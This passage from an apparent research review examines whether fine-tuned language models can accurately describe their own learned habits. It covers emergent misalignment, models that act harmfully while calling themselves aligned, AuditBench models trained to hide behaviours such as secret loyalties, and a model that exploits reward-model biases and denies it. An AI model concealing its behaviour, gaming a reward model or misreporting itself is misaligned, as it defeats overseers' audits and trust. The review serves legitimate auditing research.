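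A report can be grounded in this sense without any monitoring. Suppose a personal shopper carries a card listing Macbeth's tastes and consults it both to choose a condo and to answer questions about what Macbeth likes. The card determines the choice, so the answer has the right cause, but the shopper hasn't observed a decision being made. Preferences stored in a network's early layers could work the same way. If they do, the model's reports are knowledge about Macbeth, and it should also be able to report his preferences when speaking as Thor or the Assistant, unless something about the role prevents it.

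Singh and colleagues regard Plunkett's study as the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind, but they also think stored knowledge could explain it. They point out that the privileged access it shows is limited, because an observer confined to one conversation cannot see the weights, but one who can sample the model's choices can estimate them. The standard Song and colleagues proposed allows for an observer who can sample. Atkinson and colleagues estimated each character's weights from only 16 one-letter choices, fewer than the 24 reports they averaged to measure what the model said about those weights.

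An experimenter could test whether a report depends on what currently drives the choices by changing the preferences inside the network. Suppose an edit to the activations makes Macbeth start choosing large, dark condos. If he still says that he loves light, the report comes from a separate memory. If the report changes too, choosing and reporting share a source, but the model could still be reading the edited preferences for both tasks without monitoring its choices. To test for monitoring, the experimenter would have to alter the choice after the network had read those preferences, perhaps by steering later layers towards large condos, and see whether the report reflected the alteration.

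Training may make a model's reports depend more on its internal states. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) describes fine-tuning models to report low-level signals, such as the activation of a single neuron, while researchers altered those signals. This made the reports more accurate, especially on unfamiliar data. The improvement extended to new positions in the text but not to neurons or layers left out of the training. A model trained this way to track Macbeth's preferences might therefore still fail to report Thor's if the network stored them elsewhere.

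## When fine-tuning gives a model a new character, is its self-description accurate?

Fine-tuning can teach a model Macbeth's taste in condos without changing it in any other way, but some fine-tuning has much wider effects. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of harmful or wrong answers behaves badly on unrelated subjects, as if it had taken on a new character. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) lists praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice among the results of training on insecure code. Since no prompt describes that character, a model that describes it correctly can't be copying from its input.

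### A new character, or an old one turned up

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and cars. When a user needed money quickly, a GPT-4o model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. They compared GPT-4o's internal features before and after such training. One feature, which they call the "toxic persona", was more active in every misaligned model they examined. Steering the original GPT-4o towards this feature made it misaligned, and steering the fine-tuned models away from it suppressed their misalignment.

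The training therefore seems to strengthen something that the network learned earlier, as the persona selection model predicts. Its effect also goes deeper than ordinary role-play, since Sturgeon and colleagues found that it partly changes what the network represents as true. But the effect is easy to reverse. After a model was trained on insecure code, about 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment.

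Some models described their new character without being asked. When Wang and colleagues rewarded reasoning models for giving bad answers, the models sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning. These remarks are too infrequent to show whether models can generally describe what they have become.

### Self-ratings before and after

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) asked models directly about themselves. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 (full, mini and nano) on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code. To realign each model, they then fine-tuned it again on correct answers or secure code.

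To measure harmfulness, the researchers gave each model 320 provocative prompts, sampled ten replies to each and kept the most harmful one. For self-assessment, they used six pairs of traits, such as harmless and harmful, and four kinds of question. In the first three, the model chose one of the two words, placed itself on a scale from 0 to 10, or rated how well a statement described it. In the fourth, which was less direct, the prompt stated that harmless agents always answer in French and harmful agents in German, and the researchers noted which language the model used to answer an unrelated question. In a separate test of intentions, they asked the model what it would do in hypothetical situations with one good and one bad option.

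All the scores below run from 0 (fully aligned) to 1 (fully misaligned) and are averages over the three model sizes.

| Stage | Harmfulness | Harmful intentions | Self-assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| After wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| After realignment on trivia | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| After insecure code | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.38 |
| After realignment on code | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.22 |

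Self-assessed misalignment rose when the models became harmful and fell after realignment. This pattern was much clearer for trivia than for code. Across all 15 models, the rank correlation between harmfulness and self-assessment was 0.79. Vaugrante and colleagues conclude that developers can learn something about a model's safety by asking it.

In the middle rows of the table, self-ratings track harmfulness less closely. The realigned trivia models and the misaligned code models were about equally harmful (0.43 and 0.39), but the trivia models rated themselves at 0.15 and the code models at 0.38. The smallest realigned trivia model scored 0.60 for harmfulness and rated itself at 0.14. Realignment evidently reduced the trivia models' self-rated harmfulness faster than their actual harmfulness. Taking the worst of ten replies inflates the harmfulness scores, but it does so for the code models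 too.

Some of the rise in self-assessment scores may also have little to do with self-knowledge. The trivia models had learned to give wrong answers, and for an ordinary assistant, the wrong answer to "Do you prefer to be helpful or unhelpful?" is "unhelpful". The full-size trivia model's self-assessment was most negative on this pair of traits (0.89). Asking the same model whether some famously kind person is good or evil would show whether it gives the wrong answer about everyone. A habit of giving wrong answers can't explain the code models' scores, but those models often produced irrelevant output such as code. Two of the four question formats scored ambiguous replies as 0.5, so a model that had only become confused would look more misaligned than the original.

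### Harmful models that describe themselves as aligned

Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) later reached a less optimistic conclusion in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data and gave it what they call the two-AI identification task. The model reads descriptions of two AI systems and says which one it more closely resembles in its values, tendencies and typical behaviour. For example, one system might be cautious and challenge stereotypes, while the other considers gender equality unnecessary. They used 150 pairs of descriptions and repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 70B.

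| Training data | Qwen's harmful answers | Qwen chose the misaligned AI | Llama chose the misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 87–93% | 96–100% | 95% |
| Extreme sports advice | 87–93% | 96–100% | 81% |
| Bad medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% | 76% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% | 1% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% | 10% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% | 14% |

The second column gives the share of questions to which Qwen gave at least one clearly harmful answer in ten attempts, and each range covers the three models in its group. All six models act harmfully. Weckauff and colleagues call the first three coherent personas because they admit this, and the other three inverted personas because they describe themselves as aligned. A developer who relied on the two-AI task would have approved the security model, which gave harmful answers to more questions than any other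 model.

The split between 0% and nearly 100% probably exaggerates the difference. The researchers asked about each pair ten times and counted only the majority choice, so a model that leaned only slightly towards the aligned description could still score 0%. On the self-assessment questions, the inverted personas scored between 0.28 and 0.41, against 0.04 for the original Qwen, so their self-descriptions had moved in the right direction but not nearly far enough to be accurate. The GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code had similar scores on average, so the two studies differ less in their data than in their conclusions about how far to trust a self-report.

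It is unclear what distinguishes the two groups of training data. Bad legal advice and bad medical advice seem similar, and the directions in activation space that separate harmful from harmless answers were also similar in those models (cosine similarity of at least 0.70).

### Reporting a bad character or playing one?

The coherent personas describe themselves correctly, but Weckauff and colleagues argue that this doesn't require introspection. According to the persona selection model, training on bad financial advice makes it more likely that the Assistant is a malicious character. When someone asks this character whether it is misaligned, the network predicts that such a character would say yes. The bad advice and the confession then both express the same persona, and the network can produce the confession without examining its own states.

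This account doesn't easily explain the inverted personas, because it implies that their malicious character should confess too. A malicious character might lie, but if the account allows for both confession and denial, it predicts neither. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that some data strengthens the traits behind harmful behaviour without strengthening those behind self-description. That fits the results but doesn't explain why legal advice would have this effect and medical advice would not.

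To tell whether a model is reporting on itself or playing a part, an experimenter needs questions that the model can't answer from a general impression of the character. Two of the tests in the study come close. In the first, a model saw one of its own answers beside an invented answer of the opposite kind, harmful if its own was harmless and vice versa, and had to say which it would be more likely to give. The financial model picked its own answer 99% of the time when that answer was very harmful, but did no better than chance when it was harmless. The insecure-code model usually picked the harmless answer, whichever one it had written: 97% of the time when its own answer was harmless and 86% when its own was very harmful. Both models seem to have relied mainly on a fixed idea of what they are like.

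In the second test, each model had to predict, before answering, how harmful a judge would find its answer. All six models guessed too high for harmless answers and too low for harmful ones. The coherent personas were not visibly better at this, even though their overall descriptions of themselves were much more accurate. Noisy guesses tend towards the middle of the scale anyway, so this result doesn't rule out some ability to distinguish harmful answers from harmless ones.

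A model's self-description can also change while its behaviour stays nearly the same. Weckauff and colleagues trained Qwen first on 600 examples in which an AI assistant claims to be conscious, and then on the bad advice. These models rated themselves as more misaligned than models trained only on the bad advice, but they gave harmful answers about as often. If the ratings simply reflected behaviour, they should have been about the same too.

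The study's analysis of activations also points to separate sources for the models' answers and self-ratings. The researchers calculated one direction that separates harmful from harmless answers and another that separates misaligned from aligned self-ratings. The two were almost at right angles in every model. This is limited evidence, because directions taken from two such different tasks could easily be unrelated even if one process influenced both. It also can't explain why some personas are inverted, since the directions were almost at right angles in the coherent ones too. A better test would be to trace whether the answers and self-ratings depend on the same components, as Atkinson and colleagues did with Macbeth's preferences.

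A stronger behavioural test could use models whose bad behaviour follows an odd pattern. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. This pattern can't be inferred from a generally malicious character. If the model could report it more accurately than a second model trained on records of the first model's behaviour, that would be evidence of more specific self-knowledge.

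Even then, the model might have inferred this about itself the way people infer what others are like. Singh and colleagues point out that some philosophers count such inference as a form of introspection, and say their own criticism is aimed at stronger claims about inspecting one's internal states. A model that merely says what a villain would say isn't introspecting in either sense.

### Is there a single character to describe?

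Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, doubt that fine-tuning produces a single new character that either knows itself or does not. They asked GPT-4.1, Qwen 2.5 32B and Seed-OSS 36B "Who are you?" 100 times each, before and after training them on data that causes emergent misalignment. They grouped replies with similar meanings and checked whether each reply named the right model or developer. The original models gave one or two kinds of answer, while most of the misaligned models gave many, sometimes dozens, and often got their identity wrong.

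The misaligned models also became worse at recognising their own writing. When asked which of two news summaries they had written, nearly all of them fell to about 50% accuracy, which is chance. The GPT-4.1 model trained on insecure code still identified itself correctly, but it also could no longer pick out its own summaries. Tagade and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment destabilises the Assistant rather than replacing it with a coherent villain.

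They support this with two interventions. When they trained Qwen and Seed to answer the authorship question at random, the models became more misaligned than they were from the harmful data alone. When they left out the line "You are Qwen" that normally precedes Qwen's training conversations, the harmful data caused less misalignment, less than half as much for financial advice. The second result has another possible explanation. If the later tests still included that line, they no longer resembled the training conversations, and Dubiński and colleagues found that misalignment often appears only when a prompt resembles the conversations used in training.

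Other evidence also suggests that these characters are less unified than they look. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) re-examined a model trained on answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, which other researchers had described as adopting a Hitler persona. The model often answered "Hitler" when asked about itself, but it was equally likely to give that answer when the user asked "Who am I?" Its apparent self-description was a tendency to bring up Hitler in any context. Any study of self-description could easily check for this by also asking the model who the user is.

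By contrast, *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that emergent misalignment is the lasting acquisition of a character. Its evidence comes mainly from models that behaved consistently across many prompts after being trained on the speech of an openly evil character. Models trained on incorrect advice showed almost no misalignment in the same experiments. The two views may therefore describe different kinds of training. Thousands of lines of a villain's speech show the model a character directly, while a model trained on bad investment tips has to infer what sort of speaker would give them.

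After fine-tuning, Qwen can apparently be consistent about being misaligned but not about who it is. Weckauff et al. and Tagade et al. both trained it on risky financial and bad medical advice. In the first study it almost always identified with the misaligned AI, while in the second its answers about who it was became more varied. A model that had settled only on being bad could still answer a two-option question correctly, which would require very little self-knowledge.

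Yet a misaligned model's self-descriptions carry some trace of its behaviour. Tagade and colleagues had a misaligned GPT-4.1 answer questions about itself, then fine-tuned the original GPT-4.1 on the answers. The original became slightly more misaligned overall than the model that had written them. Fine-tuning on the original's own self-descriptions had no similar effect. But models can pass on traits through patterns in text that are unrelated to its meaning, so the trace may not be in what the self-descriptions say.

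### How little it takes

Fine-tuning usually changes a network in so many places that it is hard to tell which changes affected its self-description. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest change that would alter a model's self-description. They trained models to take financial risks, to write insecure code, or to play Make Me Say, a game in which the model tries to get the user to say a secret word. Then they asked each model about the behavior it had learned, for example whether it prefers risk or safety.

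They used low-rank adapters, in which the correction to a layer takes a simple form:

output = (W + (α / r) B A) x

Here x is the layer's input, W is its matrix of original weights, α is a constant, and A and B are the trained parts. The rank r limits how complicated the correction can be. At rank 1, A reduces the input to a single number and B is a single direction, so the adapter can only add varying amounts of that direction. This makes it very similar to a steering vector. The researchers also tried actual steering vectors, including one trained directly on the desired behaviour. Each score is the share of replies that described the trained habit.

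| What the researchers added | Risk-taking | Insecure code | Secret word "ring" | Secret word "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 adapters in every layer | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Rank-1 adapter in one layer | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Trained steering vector | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

One direction in one layer was therefore enough to produce most of the effect. This makes it less likely that the fine-tuning taught the model a sophisticated process of self-examination, although the network may already have had one. It also makes a simple explanation more attractive. A direction that represents something like "risk" could push the model towards the riskier lottery and, when the model is asked about its preferences, towards the word "risk". The choice and the description would then have a common cause, and the model would not need to notice anything about its choices.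 Morris and Plunkett's warning about causal bypassing is especially relevant here.

Bozoukov and colleagues also found that the directions for risk-taking and insecure code were nearly unrelated, with cosine similarities between −0.27 and 0.19. A vector trained for one habit produced descriptions of the other in only 10% to 22% of replies. Removing the part of the risk vectors that overlapped with the code vectors barely changed their effect. They suggest that models may be adopting context-specific "self-aware personas" rather than developing a unified self-awareness.

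The separate directions only weakly support that idea. Risk-taking and insecure code are different habits, so we would expect them to have different directions even if a single mechanism, shared by every character, turned each habit into a description. To test for such a mechanism, researchers would have to check whether the two descriptions depend on the same components in the layers after the vector is added.

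### Asking while the model plays someone else

None of these studies asked a fine-tuned model about its new disposition while it played an unrelated character. The closest result is from Dubiński and colleagues, who tested the Hitler model with various system prompts. The figures below come from tests that included an unusual formatting instruction from the training data. Without that instruction, the researchers found no unusual behaviour.

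| System prompt | Gave its name as Hitler |
|---|---|
| None | 31% |
| "When roleplaying, be funny!" | 69% |
| "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" | 0% |

Across all the system prompts tested, the share of misaligned answers to other questions ranged only from 3% to 19%, with no clear pattern. So a single line about role-play could almost completely change what the model called itself, while its behaviour changed much less. But a name is a very limited self-description, and none of these prompts gave the model a full character such as a pirate or a librarian.

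A proper test could have the Qwen model trained on risky financial advice advise clients as the Assistant and as a pirate, then ask each character how often his advice would lose a client money. The experimenter would repeat this with the original Qwen, because a pirate may give reckless advice and call himself a scoundrel without any fine-tuning. Suppose the original pirate gives reckless advice in 20 of 100 cases and the fine-tuned pirate in 70. If both pirates estimate 20, the fine-tuned pirate's description comes from the role and doesn't reflect what the training changed. If the fine-tuned pirate estimates 70, he has information about the change too, which would count against the Assistant hypothesis.

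The experimenter should also ask about traits that the training didn't change, because a pirate who now rates himself worse in every respect might give the right figure for his recklessness by luck. A rank-1 adapter would make the test more precise. The experimenter could increase its strength in small steps while the model stayed in character, and check whether the pirate's estimates rose as he became more reckless or only once the adapter was strong enough to make him say words like "risk".

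## Does steering a model into another role help it report trained-in habits?

Some of the models trained on bad advice gave harmful answers while describing themselves as aligned, so a developer can't always find out what a model has learned by asking it. Changing the model before asking may help. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that makes a model describe its own habits. A later experiment tried to get the same effect by steering the model into roles such as a spy. If that works, a character other than the Assistant may be able to report what the network has learned.

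### Training a model to describe its habits

Shenoy and colleagues made 682 fine-tuned models, each with a known habit. One brings up tidal pools whatever the subject, another adds errors when a user asks it to fix spelling, and another always picks the cheapest house. The researchers then trained a single low-rank adapter, the introspection adapter, on many of these models at once. The training minimises

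loss = −average of log p(description of habit i | question; M + Δᵢ + A)

Here M is the original network, Δᵢ is the fine-tuning that instilled habit i, and A is the introspection adapter. Every model gets the same adapter and mostly the same kind of general question, such as whether it has any unusual characteristics. The models differ mainly in Δᵢ, so the adapter can lower the loss only by making the answer depend on what each model learned. A second training stage used DPO to favour accurate descriptions over inaccurate ones.

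Another language model judged whether each description named the same specific kind of behaviour as the true description. "I sandbag on math problems" would count for a model that deliberately does badly at number theory, but "I sometimes communicate poorly" would be too vague for one that writes overlong replies. With an adapter, Qwen3 14B correctly described habits left out of the adapter's training 77.3% of the time, and the smallest Qwen3 model did so 37.7% of the time. Without an adapter, Qwen3 models of every size were correct less than 10% of the time.

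*AuditBench* (2026) provided a harder test, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours such as secret loyalty to a country. Their developers had also trained them not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. When the investigator used the introspection adapter, at least one guess was right 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next best tool. With the adapter attached, 50 of the 56 models described their hidden behaviour correctly at least once.

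The adapter also worked, though less well, when the habit was already in the network before the adapter's training. Shenoy and colleagues took two AuditBench models that never disclosed their hidden behaviour under direct questioning and trained a new adapter on copies of each, without teaching it to report that behaviour. The two models then described the behaviour in 8% and 10% of replies, compared with 22% and 26% when the researchers added the same behaviours after training the adapter.

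### Confessions from models with nothing to confess

These percentages count only correct confessions. Shenoy and colleagues acknowledge that models without any of the trained habits tend to falsely report one from the adapter's training data, and that the original network does this especially often. Adding models with harmless habits, such as acting as a careful medical expert, to the training data lowered the average rate at which misaligned AuditBench models correctly described their behaviour from 40.5% to 25.6%.

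*Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) measured how often models report habits they don't have. Kutsyk and Zieliński attached an introspection adapter to eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3 14B, asked each 100 general questions, and sampled five answers to every question. One model worked French phrases into its English replies, and at least one of its five answers to every question mentioned this. Another switched entirely to French when given a trigger word. None of its answers mentioned this, and at least 99% confidently described some other habit. Across all eight models, 59% of answers contained an invented habit.

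One of the eight models was a control that the researchers had fine-tuned on ordinary instructions, with no hidden habit. The only trait it could truthfully report was a tendency to give thorough answers. It mentioned this for 55 of the 100 questions without the adapter and for 36 with it, and most of its other answers with the adapter described habits it didn't have. A confession made with the adapter is therefore weak evidence by itself that a model has the habit it describes.

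### How much can one vector do?

Shenoy and colleagues also tried much smaller adapters on Qwen3 14B. A rank-1 adapter in a single layer achieved 68.9% of the performance of the full adapter, which had rank 16 and covered every layer. A bias vector, which is a fixed direction added at one layer, made correct descriptions 2.38 times as frequent as with no adapter. They were still infrequent, because the model rarely described its habits without an adapter.

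The bias vector is more informative than the steering vectors that Bozoukov and colleagues used, because those vectors instilled the habit as well as its description. The bias vector is identical for every model, so it can't encode that one model likes tidal pools and another likes cheap houses. If it improves the descriptions, those details must come from the fine-tuned network. Shenoy and colleagues found a trace of them in a model that had learned to add safety warnings to every sentence. Using the logit lens, they found words related to the habit in the middle layers even without an adapter, but these words faded before the output. With a rank-1 adapter, they lasted to the final layer.

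Shenoy and colleagues hypothesise that the model already had the ability and that the adapter puts it into an "introspection mode". Their conference abstract uses the phrase "faithful introspection", but in the full paper they leave open whether the models have privileged access in the sense of Binder and colleagues. They did not compare the adapter with an outsider.

Adapters can also report changes that nobody intended. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues measured how 213 publicly available fine-tuned models differed from their originals in 13 safety categories (*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, 2026). They trained adapters to report whether a model had become safer or riskier, and the adapters also worked on new models and categories. The adapters generally performed better when they received the fine-tuning's contribution to each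 layer as a separate input, which suggests that their answers depend on what the fine-tuning changed.

### The spy and the caveman

The adapter may produce an "introspection mode" by turning the Assistant into a more candid character. If so, a role vector, which is the average activation while a model plays a role, might have the same effect. An informal experiment from August 2026 tested this on Llama 3.3 70B. It used the adapter, the judging prompt and some of the fine-tuned models from Shenoy's study, along with the Assistant Axis and role vectors from Lu's study.

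Steering along the Assistant Axis in either direction did not help the model describe its habits, with or without the adapter. With the adapter attached, steering away from the Assistant made the descriptions worse. The Assistant hypothesis predicts this, but the model also became less coherent, which could explain the decline. Without the adapter, a decline would have been hard to detect if Llama, like Qwen, rarely describes its habits unaided.

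The experimenters then steered with individual roles. They chose some because their vectors pointed in a similar direction to the adapter's effect on the activations. They expected others to encourage confession (auditor, witness, psychologist, addict and skeptic) or concealment (spy, narcissist, amnesiac, caveman and robot). With the adapter attached, no role improved detection, and the caveman lowered it by 0.375 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the adapter, steering with the spy or the comedian matched and sometimes exceeded the adapter's detection rate, although the experimenters had expected the spy to encourage concealment.

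The caveman's failure is weak evidence about whether the model could access information about its trained-in habits. One model had learned to write like a secular philosopher debating invisible opponents. With only the adapter, it said that it engaged in philosophical debates with imaginary opponents. With the caveman vector added, it called itself a spirit "debating with unseen opponents the very essence of existence". The experimenters concede that a more generous judge might have accepted this. The answer apparently still contained the information, but in prose that the judge could not match to the habit. Lu and colleagues saw the same mystical style when they steered Llama strongly away from the Assistant.

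### Was it the spy who confessed?

If the spy result holds up, it could be a serious problem for the Assistant hypothesis, because a character far from the Assistant would have described the network's habits as well as a specially trained Assistant did. As with an injected concept, the result would not distinguish between the network and speaker hypotheses, because the fine-tuning is active in every role.

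But the experiment doesn't establish how far the model had moved from the Assistant. A role vector, like a persona prompt, does not guarantee that the model takes on the role. In the published example, a model that had learned to structure every explanation as a circular journey was steered with the spy vector. Its answer sounds like a chatbot describing itself warmly and contains no sign of a spy. It said that it tries to engage users on a deeper level than "a standard assistant" does, with explanations that "circle back to the initial point".

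The vector might instead have made the model less likely to deny having peculiarities, much as removing the refusal direction made Gemma report more injections. Steering can also help without a role. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), an investigator who could steer AuditBench models along an honesty direction found 83% to 91% of the hidden behaviours, compared with 42% to 44% without steering. The test covered only models that had learned their behaviour from synthetic documents. *AuditBench* found these models easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations.

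The example has another possible explanation. A model that structures every explanation as a circular journey will also do so when it explains itself. Its reply may have mentioned journeys and returning to the start because it was carrying out the habit, and the judge would then have counted this as a confession. Kutsyk and Zieliński had the same problem with their own adapter, which could make a model answer in French when it should have said that it switches to French. They added a training penalty on activations typical of performing a behaviour rather than describing it. The August experiment had no such safeguard, and many of its habits are stylistic, so they can easily appear in any reply.

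Steering can also change a model's self-description without changing its behaviour. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), vectors for general dispositions changed what models reported about themselves, but steering a model to call itself a risk-taker did not reliably make it take risks. A role vector might similarly add claims unrelated to what the network learned.

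### Counting the spy's false confessions

A model steered into the spy role could match the adapter's detection rate by mentioning many possible habits, some of which happen to be right. The August results show some sign of this. The spy and the comedian did best on recall, the share of real habits that a model reports, while the experimenters say the adapter has higher precision, the share of reported habits that are real. The experimenters also tried more than ten roles, and the best of many noisy results usually looks better than it is. They recommend repeating the test on the full pool of models and on AuditBench.

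As with injected concepts, a fairer score would subtract false positives. For the model with the habit, net detection is the share of its replies that name the habit, minus the same share for models without it, including the original Llama. In this invented example, the habit is the circular journey.

| Condition | Names the habit, model that has it | Names the habit, models that lack it | Net detection |
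|---|---|---|---|
| Introspection adapter | 40% | 2% | 38 points |
| Spy vector | 40% | 35% | 5 points |
| Random vector of equal size | 12% | 10% | 2 points |

The spy and the adapter have the same detection rate, but the spy talks about journeys nearly as often when the model has no such habit. If the real figures looked like this, the spy result would not count against the Assistant hypothesis. The hypothesis would be in doubt if the spy's net detection were close to the adapter's and the model had clearly left the Assistant role. The random vector shows how much effect any disturbance of that size would have. Each steered model would also need the usual check that its output is still coherent.

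*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) reports false confessions by a character the researchers had trained. They used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that exploits invented biases of a reward model (the system that scores replies during training) and had learned to deny doing so. After the model finished a reply, the researchers switched on an adapter containing an "honest persona", which reviewed the reply and then gave a verdict of pass or fail. Half of the replies showed the hidden behaviour.

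| Reviewer | Flagged replies with the behaviour | Passed clean replies |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself, without the honest persona | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, without the special training | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The honest persona | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The honest persona flagged about twice as many of the bad replies as the ordinary Llama did, with only a few more false alarms, so it was not just flagging every reply. Its reviews often named the particular bias. In one, it wrote that its reward model favours replies that mention the populations of countries, which an outsider could not have known.

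This is better evidence than the spy's, but it has gaps. The ordinary Llama was an outsider with no training as a reviewer, so some of the difference may come from practice at spotting bad replies. Giving it the same adapter would show how much. The model was also trained on synthetic documents about the biases, so the persona could have recalled a fact from them and recognised the behaviour in the reply. One version of the prompt has the model announce that its personality has changed, but Dietz and colleagues did not measure whether it had moved away from the Assistant, so the honest persona may still be the Assistant, with permission to admit what it did.
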